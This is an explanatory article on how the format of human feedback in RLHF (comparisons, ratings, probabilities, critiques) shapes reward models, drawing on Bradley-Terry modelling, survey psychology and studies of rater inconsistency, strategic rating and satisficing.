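# How the format of human feedback affects the values that reward models learn

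## What does a rater do, and how does the answer become a reward?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system, today most often a language model, on people's judgements of its outputs. Raters, who may be paid annotators or ordinary users, report how good the outputs are. Developers use these reports to train a second model, the reward model, which gives any output a score that predicts what raters would report. They then train the first system to earn high scores. The method suits goals that people can recognise more easily than they can define, such as giving helpful answers.

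Raters can report a judgement by choosing between two outputs, scoring one output on a scale, stating a probability, or writing down an output's strengths and weaknesses. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) lists ten kinds of feedback, including corrections and implicit signals. The developer's choice of format can matter because each format sets the rater a different mental task, and people may weigh the merits of an answer differently, or make different mistakes, depending on the task. The priorities inferred from raters' answers (their elicited values) may therefore differ from the priorities they hold, and the reward model learns only from the answers.

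OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback* (2020), an early application of the method to language, describes four steps. Developers train an initial model, collect people's comparisons of its outputs, train a reward model to predict which output people prefer, and fine-tune the initial model by reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring outputs more likely. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) includes a further step before the reward model is trained, in which someone combines the answers of raters who judged the same outputs, for instance by majority vote. The reward model saves labour. Christiano, Leike and colleagues pointed out in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017) that reinforcement learning can need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, and paying people to score all of it would cost too much. Some newer methods, such as direct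 preference optimization, skip the separate reward model and adjust the language model directly on the raters' answers, but the rater's work stays the same.

### One prompt, two answers

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives a simple example from PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on many language models. A user asks who the president of South Africa is. GPT-4 names Cyril Ramaphosa, says this was true as of its last update, and advises checking a recent source. Flan-T5-XXL, an older model, answers "Jacob Zuma", who left office in 2018. The rater prefers GPT-4's answer, labelled A here, to Flan-T5-XXL's, labelled B.

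| Format | What the rater does | What the record might hold |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise comparison | Picks the better answer | A over B |
| Graded comparison | Picks, and marks by how much | A much better than B |
| Rating | Scores each answer from 1 to 5 | A: 4, B: 1 |
| Probability | States the chance that A is better | 0.95 |
| Critique | Writes comments | "B is years out of date. A is right, but the warning is padding." |

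Only the first entry is real. The others are what a careful rater might plausibly have put down.

The comparison does not record whether A is any good. Lambert, in *Preference Data*, a chapter of his textbook on RLHF, notes that the chosen answer is often just the better of those shown, and that sometimes every answer shown is wrong. The ratings record a level of quality but not the reason for it. A may have lost its fifth point because of the warning, or because this rater never gives a five. A number between 0 and 1 is also ambiguous, since it can express either how sure the rater is that A is better or how much better A is. *Weak Human Preference Supervision For Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a 2020 paper on training agents from graded preferences, uses it in the second sense, giving the example of a person who enters 0.87 to mark the strength of a preference. Only the critique separates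 the factual error from the matter of style, but it is also the only entry in the table that a standard reward model cannot use as a training target without conversion.

### Four steps to an answer

Survey researchers have studied this sort of task for decades, since questionnaires also turn judgements into data. In the 1980s the psychologist Roger Tourangeau divided answering a question into four steps, in a paper that appears in Tourangeau, Bradburn and colleagues, *Background Papers*. People must understand the question, recall relevant information, form a judgement, and map that judgement onto one of the available responses. Each step can fail independently. If an interviewer asks whether they have seen a doctor in the past two weeks, some people will misunderstand the period, some will forget or misdate a visit, and some will not mention one to avoid embarrassment.

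The rater with the South African question goes through much the same steps. The rater first decides what "better" means, which developers sometimes leave open on purpose. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai and colleagues, 2022) describes early work at the AI company Anthropic in which crowdworkers largely used their own intuitions about what counts as helpful or harmful. Next, the rater has to recall who the president is, or look it up. Bai and colleagues expected little fact-checking, and found that their raters often preferred responses with broken web links. The rater then weighs correctness against the tiresome warning, and finally presses a button, picks a number or starts to type.

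Tourangeau wrote about interviews, so matching his steps to feedback formats is an inference from what each format requires:

- A comparison puts most of the load on judgement. The rater has to read two texts, keep both in mind and trade their merits against each other, but once that is done the mapping is trivial.
- A rating shifts the load to mapping. The rater must decide what a 4 is, which usually means recalling what earlier 4s looked like.
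- A probability also makes mapping hard, and it adds a second judgement on top of the first, since the rater has to assess how far to trust the initial verdict.
- A critique draws most on recall, and it replaces the mapping step with composition. Open-ended questions make people formulate an answer instead of selecting one, a process Tourangeau set aside as too complicated to cover.

The format may also change how a person reaches a judgement. Tourangeau distinguished attitudes that people retrieve ready-made from attitudes that they compute on the spot, and he suggested that the form of the question can influence which they do. People may recall and combine more detail when asked how far they agree with a statement than when asked for a simple evaluation. If something similar holds for raters, two formats could lead them to draw on different considerations before they record an answer.

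The four-step account is more a framework than a finding. People skip steps or answer before the interviewer has finished the question, and there is little direct evidence that they follow the sequence as described. In a later review, *The survey response process from a cognitive viewpoint*, Tourangeau (2018) judged that the framework still generates useful research but needs to be supplemented with accounts of motivation and of the interview as a social encounter. For example, a tired or hurried rater may understand the task and still answer carelessly.

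### From choices to scores

To train on comparisons, developers need a rule that connects a score for each answer to the choices people make. Nearly all of them use the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. Write r(A) for the reward model's score for answer A. The model gives the probability that a rater picks A over B as

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If the two scores are equal, the probability that the rater prefers A is one half. As the reward margin r(A) − r(B) grows, that probability approaches 1. Chess ratings work the same way, in that the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often the stronger one wins.

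Training adjusts the reward model so that the choices raters made become as probable as possible. For a single comparison, the quantity to minimise (the loss) is

loss = −log P(chosen over rejected)

The loss is 0.69 at a margin of zero, 0.29 at a margin of 1.10, and 0.05 at a margin of 3. If the reward model scores the rejected answer 1.10 higher than the chosen one, the loss is 1.39. Training on each comparison therefore pushes the chosen answer's score up and the rejected answer's score down, and it pushes harder the more wrong the model was.

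Suppose now that 100 raters compare A and B, and 75 of them pick A. The average loss is

−0.75 log P − 0.25 log(1 − P)

where P stands for the predicted probability of choosing A. This is smallest when P equals 0.75. Solving the Bradley-Terry formula for the margin gives

r(A) − r(B) = log(0.75 / 0.25) = log 3 ≈ 1.10

So a 75% win rate corresponds to a margin of about 1.10, and a 90% win rate to about 2.20. The margin depends only on how the choices split. If all 100 raters had found A very slightly better, the win rate would be 100% and the loss would keep pushing the margin up without limit. If 75 had felt strongly that A was better and 25 had leaned faintly the other way, the margin would still be 1.10. In practice, most pairs get only one or a few judgements, so the reward model has to estimate the split from similar pairs.

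Bai and colleagues tested the predicted probabilities on comparisons held out of training. They plotted how often the reward model agreed with the rater at each margin and compared the results with the Bradley-Terry curve. A model trained only on helpfulness data followed the curve closely, while one trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness data was slightly under-confident. This is good evidence that the formula can describe raters' choices, but it doesn't show whether those choices reflect what the raters care about.

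The formula also rests on a psychological assumption. Christiano and colleagues noted that it is a special case of the psychologist Duncan Luce's choice rule, in which people pick each option with a probability equal to its share of the options' total value. Tourangeau did not find this rule an appealing account of how people select survey responses. He thought it more intuitive that people eliminate options that lack a desired feature, as the psychologist Amos Tversky had proposed. A rater who rejects B on reading the word "Zuma" is doing this, and nothing in the rest of the answer would have changed the decision. A single score can imitate this behaviour only if the error carries a very large penalty.

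### What the scores leave out

Adding 5 to the scores of both A and B leaves the margin unchanged, and so every predicted choice too. Liu and colleagues state more generally that comparisons identify only differences in reward. Because raters normally compare answers to the same prompt, one could even add a different constant for each prompt without changing the predicted choices. This does no harm when training only has to favour one answer over another to the same question, but it matters if someone reads the score as a grade. A reward of 2 for the Ramaphosa answer does not mean that the answer is good, or that it is better than an answer with a reward of 1 to another question.

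Ratings do fix a level. The usual way to train on them is to make the reward model's score match the rater's number and to penalise the squared error:

loss = (r(A) − rating of A)²

If three raters give A a 3, a 4 and a 5, the loss is smallest when the reward model scores A at their mean, 4. If it scores B at 1, the margin is 3 points on the rating scale, and the size of a point depends on how raters use the scale. A Bradley-Terry margin of 3 would mean that 95% of people choose A over B, but ratings don't measure that percentage.

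Stated probabilities fit into the comparison loss with little change. The developer replaces the 0.75 in the calculation above with the rater's own number, which serves as a soft label, a training target between 0 and 1. A single stated probability of 0.87 gives a margin of about 1.90, whereas estimating that margin from plain choices would take many raters. Christiano and colleagues already used a simple version of this method. They set the target to one half when a rater called two options equally good and discarded the pair when a rater could not compare them. Critiques need more work because a person or another model must first turn the text into a score or a choice.

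### When developers pool formats

All these losses train the same kind of object, a function r that gives each output one number, so researchers can combine data from different formats. Doing so assumes procedure invariance, the idea from decision research that equivalent ways of asking reveal the same order of preference. Survey findings give reason to doubt this assumption. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023), which applies such findings to data labelling, cites evidence that people answer differently when asked whether the government should "forbid" cigarette advertisements than when asked whether it should "allow" them. These effects are more likely with questions of opinion than with questions of fact, and much of what raters judge is opinion.

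Suppose 100 people choose between two answers and 75 pick the first. Another 100 people rate each answer separately, and 75 of them give the second the higher score. If a developer converts the ratings into pairs and merges the two sets, the 200 comparisons are evenly split, and the loss is lowest when the reward model scores both answers equally, even though each group favored one. This kind of conversion is common. Lambert describes how, in the widely used UltraFeedback dataset, the highest-rated answer to a prompt is paired with a randomly chosen lower-rated one. If the developer instead keeps the ratings as numbers and adds the squared-error loss to the comparison loss, the two losses can conflict even when both groups prefer the same answer, because a gap of three rating points and a 75% win rate call for different margins between the reward model's scores.

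A single feedback format can have problems with reliability, which is whether a measure gives the same result when repeated, or validity, which is whether it measures what it is meant to measure. Bai and colleagues found that Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers on only about 63% of comparisons, when chance would have produced 50%. That is low if everyone was trying to apply one standard. Coyne argues, however, that disagreement is not a defect where raters are supposed to represent a varied population, so agreement rates mean little until the developer has decided what the raters are for. High agreement would not establish validity either, because raters can all make the same mistake, such as being misled by the same dead web link. For this reason, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) put validity first in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*. They argue that one has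 to ask whether raters' answers are preferences at all before asking how to combine them, because people often construct a preference only when someone asks for it.

### How comparisons became the standard

The choice of comparisons goes back to experiments with simulated robots and Atari games, in which Christiano and colleagues showed people pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and asked which was better. They chose comparisons mainly because they had found that people could give consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores, though they reported no figures for this. When they tested the two training signals, predicting comparisons worked much better than predicting scores on the robotics tasks, but neither was consistently better on the Atari games. The scores in that test came from a program that knew the true reward, so the test showed how well a neural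 network fits numbers of widely varying size, not how well people assign scores. The raters' task, which took three to five seconds on average, was also much lighter than comparing two long answers about a tax problem.

According to Lambert, the most common format as of 2026 is a graded comparison. It typically has five options: A much better, A better, a tie, B better, B much better. Anthropic's early interface had eight options, an even number, so there was no middle option for a tie. Some projects collect feedback in several formats at once. For example, the MultiPref dataset records whether each preference is slight or clear, which answer is more helpful, which is more truthful, which is more harmless, and the rater's written justification. *ResponseRank* (2025) uses this dataset to study strength of preference.

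Much of this detail never reaches the reward model. Bai and colleagues dropped every comparison where the rater chose the weakest available preference, and gave the rest equal weight regardless of how strong the preference was. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, says that reducing comparisons to chosen and rejected responses is still the most common practice. For Llama 2, Meta added a term to the loss that required a larger margin between reward scores where raters saw a larger difference, but removed it for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing gains. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (2023) lists the idea that pairwise preferences can serve as a basis for human values at all among the field's presumptions.

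Consumer products tend to use simpler feedback. Many show thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each response, and ChatGPT has at times shown users two responses and asked them to pick one. A thumb is a rating on a two-point scale, given only by users who choose to click. Some applications use these clicks for training and others only for evaluation, and outsiders can seldom tell which. Lambert considers the collection of preference data one of the most opaque parts of the process, and writes that, as of 2026, no open model has come with both its full human preference data and the methods used to collect it. Coyne found that technical reports often give only partial reasons, or none, for the design choices they describe.

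## Do raters hold the preferences they report?

People sometimes give an opinion when they have none in mind. In 1947 an American market researcher asked the public about a fictitious law, the Metallic Metals Act, and offered four opinions to choose from, and 70% of respondents claimed to have one. The Bradley-Terry formula treats a rater's choice as a slightly noisy reading of scores the rater already has in mind. But an interface that shows two AI outputs and a row of buttons can also collect preferences that raters didn't have before they were asked, and developers can't tell from the record which preferences the raters care about.

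### Answers made up on the spot

Political scientists call such answers non-attitudes, an idea that goes back to a 1964 chapter by Philip Converse. He studied interviews in which the same Americans answered the same political questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960, and found that on some issues a person's answers at different times were only weakly related. If people were gradually changing their minds, answers four years apart should match less well than answers two years apart. But on a question about leaving electricity and housing to private business, the gap in time made little difference. Converse concluded that a minority held firm views and the rest were in effect answering at random. Christopher Achen objected in 1975 that vague questions could produce the same instability in people with stable views.

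John Zaller argued in a 1992 book on public opinion that people hold conflicting considerations about an issue rather than one fixed opinion, and that when asked for an opinion, they sample whichever considerations come to mind. In 1995 the psychologist Paul Slovic argued more generally that people often construct preferences while answering. The evidence includes framing effects, in which describing the same outcome as "90% survival" or "10% mortality" leads to different choices, and cases where people choose one option but assign a higher value to the other.

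The difference between these accounts matters for training. A rater's answer contains no information about values if Converse is right about that rater, but it contains some if Zaller or Slovic is right, because it reflects a consideration the rater gives weight to, even if a different one might have come to mind an hour later.

### Preferences that people discover

The economist Charles Plott responded to the work on construction in 1996 with his discovered preference hypothesis, which holds that people have consistent preferences but poor access to them at first. Their early choices in an unfamiliar task are impulsive, then become more consistent as they gain practice, face real incentives and see the results of what they chose. Itamar Simonson, a marketing scholar whose own experiments had shown that context sways choices, argued in 2008 that researchers had taken the idea of construction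 too far. He thought that some preferences are inherent and lie dormant until experience reveals them. For example, a shop display may sway which pillow someone buys, but they know whether they like it after sleeping on it for a week.

These replies are less reassuring about raters than about shoppers. Paid annotators get plenty of practice at rating, but they rarely act on the advice in an output or learn whether it worked. A user who cooks the recipe or files the tax form does find out, but usually too late to click thumbs up or down. So even if Plott and Simonson are right that stable preferences exist, raters may be giving feedback before they have discovered theirs.

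### The same rater, twice

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for unstable answers in two existing datasets. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), 1,500 people held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. Participants scored each answer by moving a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", and the researchers stored its position as a number from 1 to 100 without showing it to them. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people scored the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100. The scale gave a question about the weather in Seattle as its example of 0 and one about trafficking children as its example of 100.

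Ghafouri and colleagues searched for pairs of similar items that the same person had scored, and called a pair inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points. They found 136 inconsistent pairs out of 683 in PRISM (20%) and 240 out of 673 in PluriHarms (36%).

Both counts probably overstate the problem. Of the 136 PRISM pairs, 135 had identical prompts but only 65 also had identical answers. In the rest, the rater scored two different texts, so a gap in scores may mean only that one was better. The paper also reports that the median PRISM rater was inconsistent on 56% of similar pairs, which is hard to reconcile with 20% overall. The 56% figure seems to come from a much larger pool, since an appendix that applies the same similarity threshold lists 43,933 pairs, 55% of them inconsistent. PRISM showed raters up to four models' answers to each opening prompt, which would yield about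 48,000 pairs of answers to the same prompt. If those make up most of the pool, much of the "inconsistency" is raters preferring one model's answer to another's.

The 673 PluriHarms judgements come from seven pairs of prompts, only three of which Ghafouri and colleagues considered equivalent. In one of the others, one prompt asks for a description of children tormenting a cat and the other asks for a more graphic version. By the definitions in the paper's appendix, raters scored the worse prompt more than 15 points higher in 106 judgements on the non-equivalent pairs. The paper later classes these 106 as consistent, although they meet the criterion for the 240.

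The three equivalent pairs give cleaner evidence. In 17% of the 281 judgements on these pairs, the two scores were more than 30 points apart. One rater gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to manipulate boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown. Scores differed by more than 30 points in 24% of judgements on this pair, compared with 5% on a pair about the education of Goldman Sachs executives. The average score also fell from 80 to 65 between the two reactor prompts, so wording affected the group's scores as well as individuals', perhaps because people without technical knowledge couldn't tell that the requests were equivalent.

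### The 44 identical items

Ghafouri and colleagues then narrowed the PRISM pairs to those where prompt, answer and model were all the same. This left 44 cases, with gaps of 15 to 90 points, averaging 35. They classified each case after coding the type of content, the quality of the answer, the pattern of scores, whether different criteria could conflict, and whether anyone could plausibly hold a stable preference about it.

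| Classification | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 (57%) | A friendly reply to "Hello", scored 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 (32%) | A neutral reply on whether Kanye West is a good role model, scored 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artefact | 4 (9%) | A reply that repeats the prompt word for word, scored 47 and 1 |
| Real but unsettled preference | 1 (2%) | Agreement with a remark about leaders of insurrections, scored 63 and 85 |

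The table includes only cases where the scores disagreed, and the paper does not report how many identical items raters scored alike, so the 57% figure is not the share of all ratings that are non-attitudes. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot estimate how common non-attitudes are.

The classification also depends on what the coders could imagine. They labelled a case a non-attitude when they could not think of a reasonable preference that would explain the scores, and all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and the like received this label. They take the close match between type of content and category as evidence that the taxonomy captures real distinctions. But they classified cases partly by type of content and by whether a preference was plausible, so much of the match results from the way they classified.

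PRISM's design suggests some more mundane explanations for the inconsistent ratings. After the opening turn, Kirk and colleagues' interface showed two answers from the same model together. A model replying to "thank you" may well produce the same sentence twice, so some of the repeated ratings may have come from a single screen. Kirk and colleagues also found spikes at 50 from sliders that nobody had moved, and four of the inconsistent items that Ghafouri and colleagues print, including the greeting, have a 50 among their scores. In the opening turn, the top-scoring model went on to continue the conversation, so a rater facing four similar greetings might have pushed one slider to 100 just to pick a model. Scores of 10 and 100 for the same greeting still don't look like a considered view of greetings, but these explanations leave open whether the rater had no preference or was using the slider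 to express something else.

### Are consistent raters harsher?

The most striking claim in the paper is that inconsistency biases harm judgements in one direction. Items in PluriHarms do not repeat, so Ghafouri and colleagues used an indirect measure. They sorted the prompts into themes such as privacy or self-harm and computed, for each rater and theme,

inconsistency ratio = variance of the rater's scores within the theme / variance expected in random sets of the same rater's scores

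A low ratio means that the rater gives similar scores to prompts on the same theme. Raters below the median ratio gave harm scores 13 points higher on average than those above it, and the correlation between ratio and average harm score was −0.65.

But prompts on the same theme are not equally harmful. Li and colleagues deliberately generated prompts across the whole range from benign to harmful, so a discerning rater should give them different scores. Suppose two people score ten prompts, five of them about privacy. In rising order of severity, a strict rater gives the privacy prompts 85, 95, 100, 100 and 100, and the others 0, 10, 20, 50 and 60. A lenient rater gives the privacy prompts 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100, and the others 0, 0, 10, 20 and 30. Both raters are consistent and respect the order of severity. Yet the strict rater's ratio is about 0.03 and the lenient rater's is 0.86, because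 the strict rater's privacy scores are squeezed against the top of the scale. Dividing by each person's overall spread doesn't fix this when scores bunch at the top only in the harmful themes. This ceiling pushes the correlation in the direction that Ghafouri and colleagues found, but how much of the reported correlation it explains is unknown.

The claim that filtering out inconsistent raters flips the majority harm classification for 18.6% of prompts relies on the same measure. In a simulation, Ghafouri and colleagues repeatedly drew five raters per prompt and took the majority verdict, with a score of 50 as the dividing line. The verdict changed on 17 prompts when they drew only from the more consistent half of the raters, and on 11 when they drew only from the less consistent half. The published figure is probably the sum of the two, which is 28 of 150 prompts, or 18.7%. If so, removing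 the less consistent half of the raters flips only 17 prompts, or 11%. Li and colleagues had also aimed for 64% of the prompts to fall near the middle of the harm range, where a small shift in scores tips a majority. Drawing from a random half of the raters would flip some verdicts too, but Ghafouri and colleagues don't report that comparison.

PluriHarms also contains evidence that raters were judging rather than guessing. Most raters had ratios below 1, so their scores within a theme were closer together than chance would produce. Li and colleagues also found that features of the prompts, such as whether they involved harm to children, explained 27% of the variation in scores, which would not happen if the scores were pure non-attitudes.

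### Inattention and noise

A simpler explanation for unstable answers is that raters weren't paying attention. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that the inconsistencies vary with wording and content, and persist among people who pass attention checks and score clear-cut items consistently. They also found that demographic, political and psychological traits explained almost none of the differences in inconsistency between raters, so developers can't screen out inconsistent raters by background. These findings are good evidence against the idea that a few careless people cause the problem, but weaker evidence against lapses by attentive people, which seem the best explanation for a score of 91 given to a reply that merely echoed the prompt.

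Another objection is that machine learning already has tools for noisy labels. A developer can estimate how reliable each rater is, or how difficult each item is, and have the reward model discount labels accordingly. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that these tools exist, and that someone who picks A over B in 75% of contexts has a weak preference worth training on. They object to treating every unstable answer the same way. They argue that a developer should drop a score that reflects no underlying preference, but that an answer that shifts with the wording is still informative as long as the wording stays fixed. They add that standard noise models would miss the bias towards lenient harm judgements. This last claim has the same problems as the inconsistency ratio, but the argument for different remedies doesn't depend on it. They say it is still an open question whether filtering or reweighting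 raters produces a better reward model.

### Moral dilemmas, asked again and again

Studies that repeat questions on purpose avoid many of these difficulties. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. The patients differed in features such as years of life to be gained, dependants and time on the waiting list. Participants judged 60 pairs in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the pairs appeared in every session, with the patients and features rearranged to make the repeats harder to recognise.

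In the larger of two experiments, with 52 people in the analysis, participants gave their usual answer about 99% of the time on three pairs where nearly everyone agreed. On three controversial pairs, they did so 86% to 88% of the time (the minimum possible is 50%). Only five people gave the same answer every time on all six pairs.

People do not seem to have changed their answers because they were rushing. On one controversial pair, they took 13.7 seconds on average when they departed from their usual answer and 9.1 seconds when they stuck to it. The changes were not misclicks either, since participants had to confirm each choice and went back less than 2% of the time. People changed their answers more often when the choice was close. Boerstler and colleagues used a Bradley-Terry model to estimate how much weight each person put on each feature. The further apart those weights placed the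 two patients in a controversial pair, the more stable that person's answers were.

Someone with real priorities would behave this way when two options nearly tie, as the Bradley-Terry formula predicts. Someone who picks one patient 86% of the time in effect has a margin of about 1.8. A developer who asks each person only once can't measure that person's margin. A margin calculated from everyone's answers depends only on how the choices split, so 75 people firmly on one side and 25 on the other can look the same as 100 people who all waver.

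Near-ties may not fully explain the inconsistency, though. Boerstler and colleagues also trained a separate model on each person's answers in each session, then compared the models' predictions across every possible pair of patients. Models of the same person from two sessions agreed on 80% of pairs, and models of two different people agreed on 73%. For a simulated participant who always followed one fixed rule, agreement was 89%, so fitting models to so few answers explains only part of the shortfall from 100%.

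Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, ran a larger version with 404 people who completed at least three sessions. Participants changed their answers to repeated pairs 6% to 20% of the time, more often when the features favored different options. Models fitted to the same person's sessions also agreed less when the sessions were further apart. By Converse's reasoning, that points to gradual change and not only random answering. Over the sessions, some participants moved to simpler rules that used fewer features. The choices alone don't show whether these people were discovering what mattered to them, as Plott might say, or were tired after a few hundred kidney dilemmas.

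The distinction matters for the reward model because random wavering averages out over many answers, but if people's views move, a model trained on their early answers will be wrong about later ones. Keswani and colleagues found that error in predicting participants' choices was 5% to 16% higher for the most unstable people than for the stable ones, and that it grew over time for the unstable group. They argue that developers should follow changes that come from reflection and ignore those that come from tiredness, and that choices alone are a poor way to tell the two apart.

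### Raters who know they are training an AI

People may also deliberately report a preference they don't hold. *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) tested this with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. In five experiments, participants played differently when they knew that their decisions would train an AI. *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, an article from the researchers' university, WashU, reports that each experiment had roughly 200 to 300 participants and describes the change as a move towards appearing more fair and just. The title of an earlier paper by the same team, *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, indicates that this change could cost participants money. In that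 paper, the team asked whether people still change their behaviour when the training brings them no benefit.

These players arguably reported a preference too, but about how an AI should behave rather than what they would accept themselves. That might be the better preference for a developer to measure. But the same person can then sincerely give different answers depending on what they think the answers are for, and some people may want to teach an AI something other than fairness. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2025), in *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?*, distinguish an intuitive change in how people respond, driven by social norms, from a deliberate one aimed at personal gain, and designed three further experiments to examine how much people deliberate. The motive matters because a rater who follows a norm will probably lean the same way as other raters, while one who pursues a private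 aim may not.

Judging chatbot answers is quite different from bargaining over small sums. Paid raters normally know that their work trains an AI, so there is no unaware group to compare them with, and they rarely lose anything by a single choice. The experiments show that people respond to how their data will be used, but they don't show how much this shifts ordinary preference labels.

### What asking again can detect

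A rater may give an unstable or puzzling answer because they have no preference, because their preference depends on context, or because they have a stable preference about a different question. The last case is easy to overlook. Suppose a user writes that they have failed an exam and asks how to tell their parents, and raters must choose the more helpful of two answers. A rater who takes "helpful" to mean informative picks the answer with a plan for the conversation, while one who takes it to mean supportive picks the answer that begins with sympathy. The two may well agree about what a distressed student needs and differ only in how they interpret the developer's question.

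| What lies behind the answer | Same question repeated | Same question reworded | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preference | Answers vary | Answers vary | Drop the answer, or offer "can't judge" |
| Preference that depends on context | Answers vary with what comes to mind | Answers shift with the wording | Fix the context, or ask in several |
| Stable preference about a different question | Answers stay the same | Answers mostly stay the same | Define the criterion |

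Repeating a question can show that a rater's answers are unstable, but not why. Someone with no opinion and someone facing a near-tie will both split their answers about evenly. Similar questions can distinguish the two, because the person facing a near-tie becomes consistent once the options differ more, as Boerstler and colleagues' participants did on the uncontroversial pairs. Rewording the question tests for framing effects only if the rater would agree that both versions mean the same thing, which is doubtful for the reactor prompts. If the repeats come too close together, people may just remember their earlier answers. Even consistent answers don't guarantee a settled preference, since people will sometimes defend a choice that an experimenter has secretly swapped for the one they made.

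Strategic answers can also stay the same when people are tested again, so a retest can make them look reliable. The St. Louis Post-Dispatch (2024) reported that participants in Treiman and colleagues' research came back two or three days later and played as they had before, even after hearing that they were no longer training an AI.

The same goes for a rater who always reads "helpful" as "supportive". Results from PRISM suggest that such gaps may be common. Kirk and colleagues asked people in advance how much they valued qualities such as factuality or creativity, and after each conversation asked how much those qualities had mattered in their choice of model. The two sets of answers were only weakly correlated. Interpretation might explain this, but so might context, and Kirk and colleagues also mention the design of the task. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest two ways to find out what raters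 take a criterion to mean. One is to interview some raters about how they reached their judgements. The other is differential item functioning analysis, a technique from educational testing that checks whether people who are alike on the quality being measured answer an item differently depending on their group.

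## What happens when judging takes more effort than the rater gives?

A rater who knows what they want can still give poor feedback if it takes too long to find out which output provides it. Suppose a rater who cares about accuracy has to compare two 600-word answers about inheritance tax. They would need to read both, notice where the answers contradict each other, and look up which is right. That could take 20 minutes, and the rater may be willing to spend only two.

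In 1991, the psychologist Jon Krosnick described how survey respondents handle this problem. He called this behaviour satisficing, Herbert Simon's term for settling on an acceptable option instead of searching for the best one. Krosnick argued that people are more likely to satisfice when a question is difficult, and less likely when they have more ability and motivation. In the weak form, they still recall information and make a judgement, but incompletely or with a bias. In the strong form, they skip both steps and simply read the question and pick a response that looks reasonable.

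The feedback format mostly affects how difficult the judging is. Ability varies between raters, so a tax adviser may spot in seconds an error that someone else would have to look up. Motivation depends on the setting. A rater paid per item earns more by going faster, and a user asked to choose between two answers usually came to the chatbot for something else.

Satisficing looks different in each format:

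- In a comparison, the rater takes the first answer that seems acceptable and barely reads the other, or chooses "equal" to avoid deciding.
- On a rating scale, the rater gives one output after another the same score.
- When the interface asks whether a statement about the output is true, the rater agrees with it.
- When it asks for a probability, the rater enters 50%.
- In a critique, the rater writes something like "clear and well organised", which would fit almost any output.

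Krosnick wrote about surveys, so the entries on probabilities and critiques are extrapolations. None of these signs is conclusive by itself, since a careful rater would also give three equally good answers the same score and call a near-tie "equal". Patterns over many items are more informative. If the interface places answers at random, a careful rater should pick the left-hand one about half the time. A rater who picks it in 70% of several hundred comparisons probably isn't reading both answers.

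### How researchers measure effort

| Measure | What it records | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| NASA-TLX questionnaire | How demanding the task felt afterwards | Effort that people didn't notice or have forgotten |
| Response time | Seconds between seeing the item and answering | Whether the time went on reading, thinking or a phone call |
| Second simultaneous task | How slowly people react to a signal while judging | Whether their eyes or hands were busy, rather than their minds |
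| Eye tracking | Where people look, for how long, and how wide their pupils are | Whether they understood what they looked at |

The NASA-TLX (Task Load Index), introduced in 1988, measures workload on six scales: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration. In the original procedure, people also compare the scales in pairs to say which matter more, and their choices set each scale's weight in the overall score. *Just Like This* (2026), a study of graphics interfaces, takes a plain average instead, which is now more common and correlates closely with the weighted score. Many studies also drop scales or change their length, so a workload of 5 in one study may not mean the same as a 5 in another.

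Eye tracking can also measure pupil size. Daniel Kahneman and Jackson Beatty showed in 1966 that people's pupils widen as they hold more digits in memory. But pupils also respond to light, so a bright screen can hide the effect.

A more basic problem is that all four methods measure the effort people spend, not the effort the task requires. A rater who glances at two long answers and picks the longer one will finish quickly, react promptly to a signal and report a light workload. Low measured effort therefore counts in a format's favor only if the raters' judgments are also good.

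### Are comparisons easier?

Comparisons have a reputation for being easy as well as consistent. Koppol, Admoni and Simmons (2021), in *Interaction Considerations in Learning from Humans*, tested how demanding people find four ways of teaching a machine. Of their 144 online participants, half worked with a simulated lunar lander and half with captions for photographs. Everyone used all four formats, in varying order, with five questions in each:

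- demonstrating, by flying the lander or typing a one-word caption
- giving one attempt a thumbs-up or thumbs-down
- choosing the better of two attempts
- marking the best stretch of a flight, or the part of the photograph that best justified the caption

While they answered, participants had to press a key whenever a circle on the screen turned pink. Koppol and colleagues recorded the participants' reaction times, response times, and own ratings of mental effort and frustration.

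Marking parts was the most demanding format and the least usable in both tasks. Thumbs and demonstrations were the least demanding, and comparisons fell in between. Koppol and colleagues had expected effort to rise with the number of possible responses. Demonstrations don't fit that expectation, because there are far more ways to fly a lander than to choose between two videos. Perhaps people find it easier to do a simple task than to judge someone else's attempt, though this would hardly apply to a harder task, such as writing a good answer about inheritance tax.

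*Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning* (White, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compared ratings and choices more directly. Twenty people spent 30 minutes rating single clips of a simulated robot as good or bad and 30 minutes choosing the better clip from a pair, in random order. Each clip lasted one or two seconds. Participants gave about 14.0 ratings per minute, compared with 8.7 choices. They also found choosing more demanding and discouraging, and felt less successful at it, although they liked the two formats equally.

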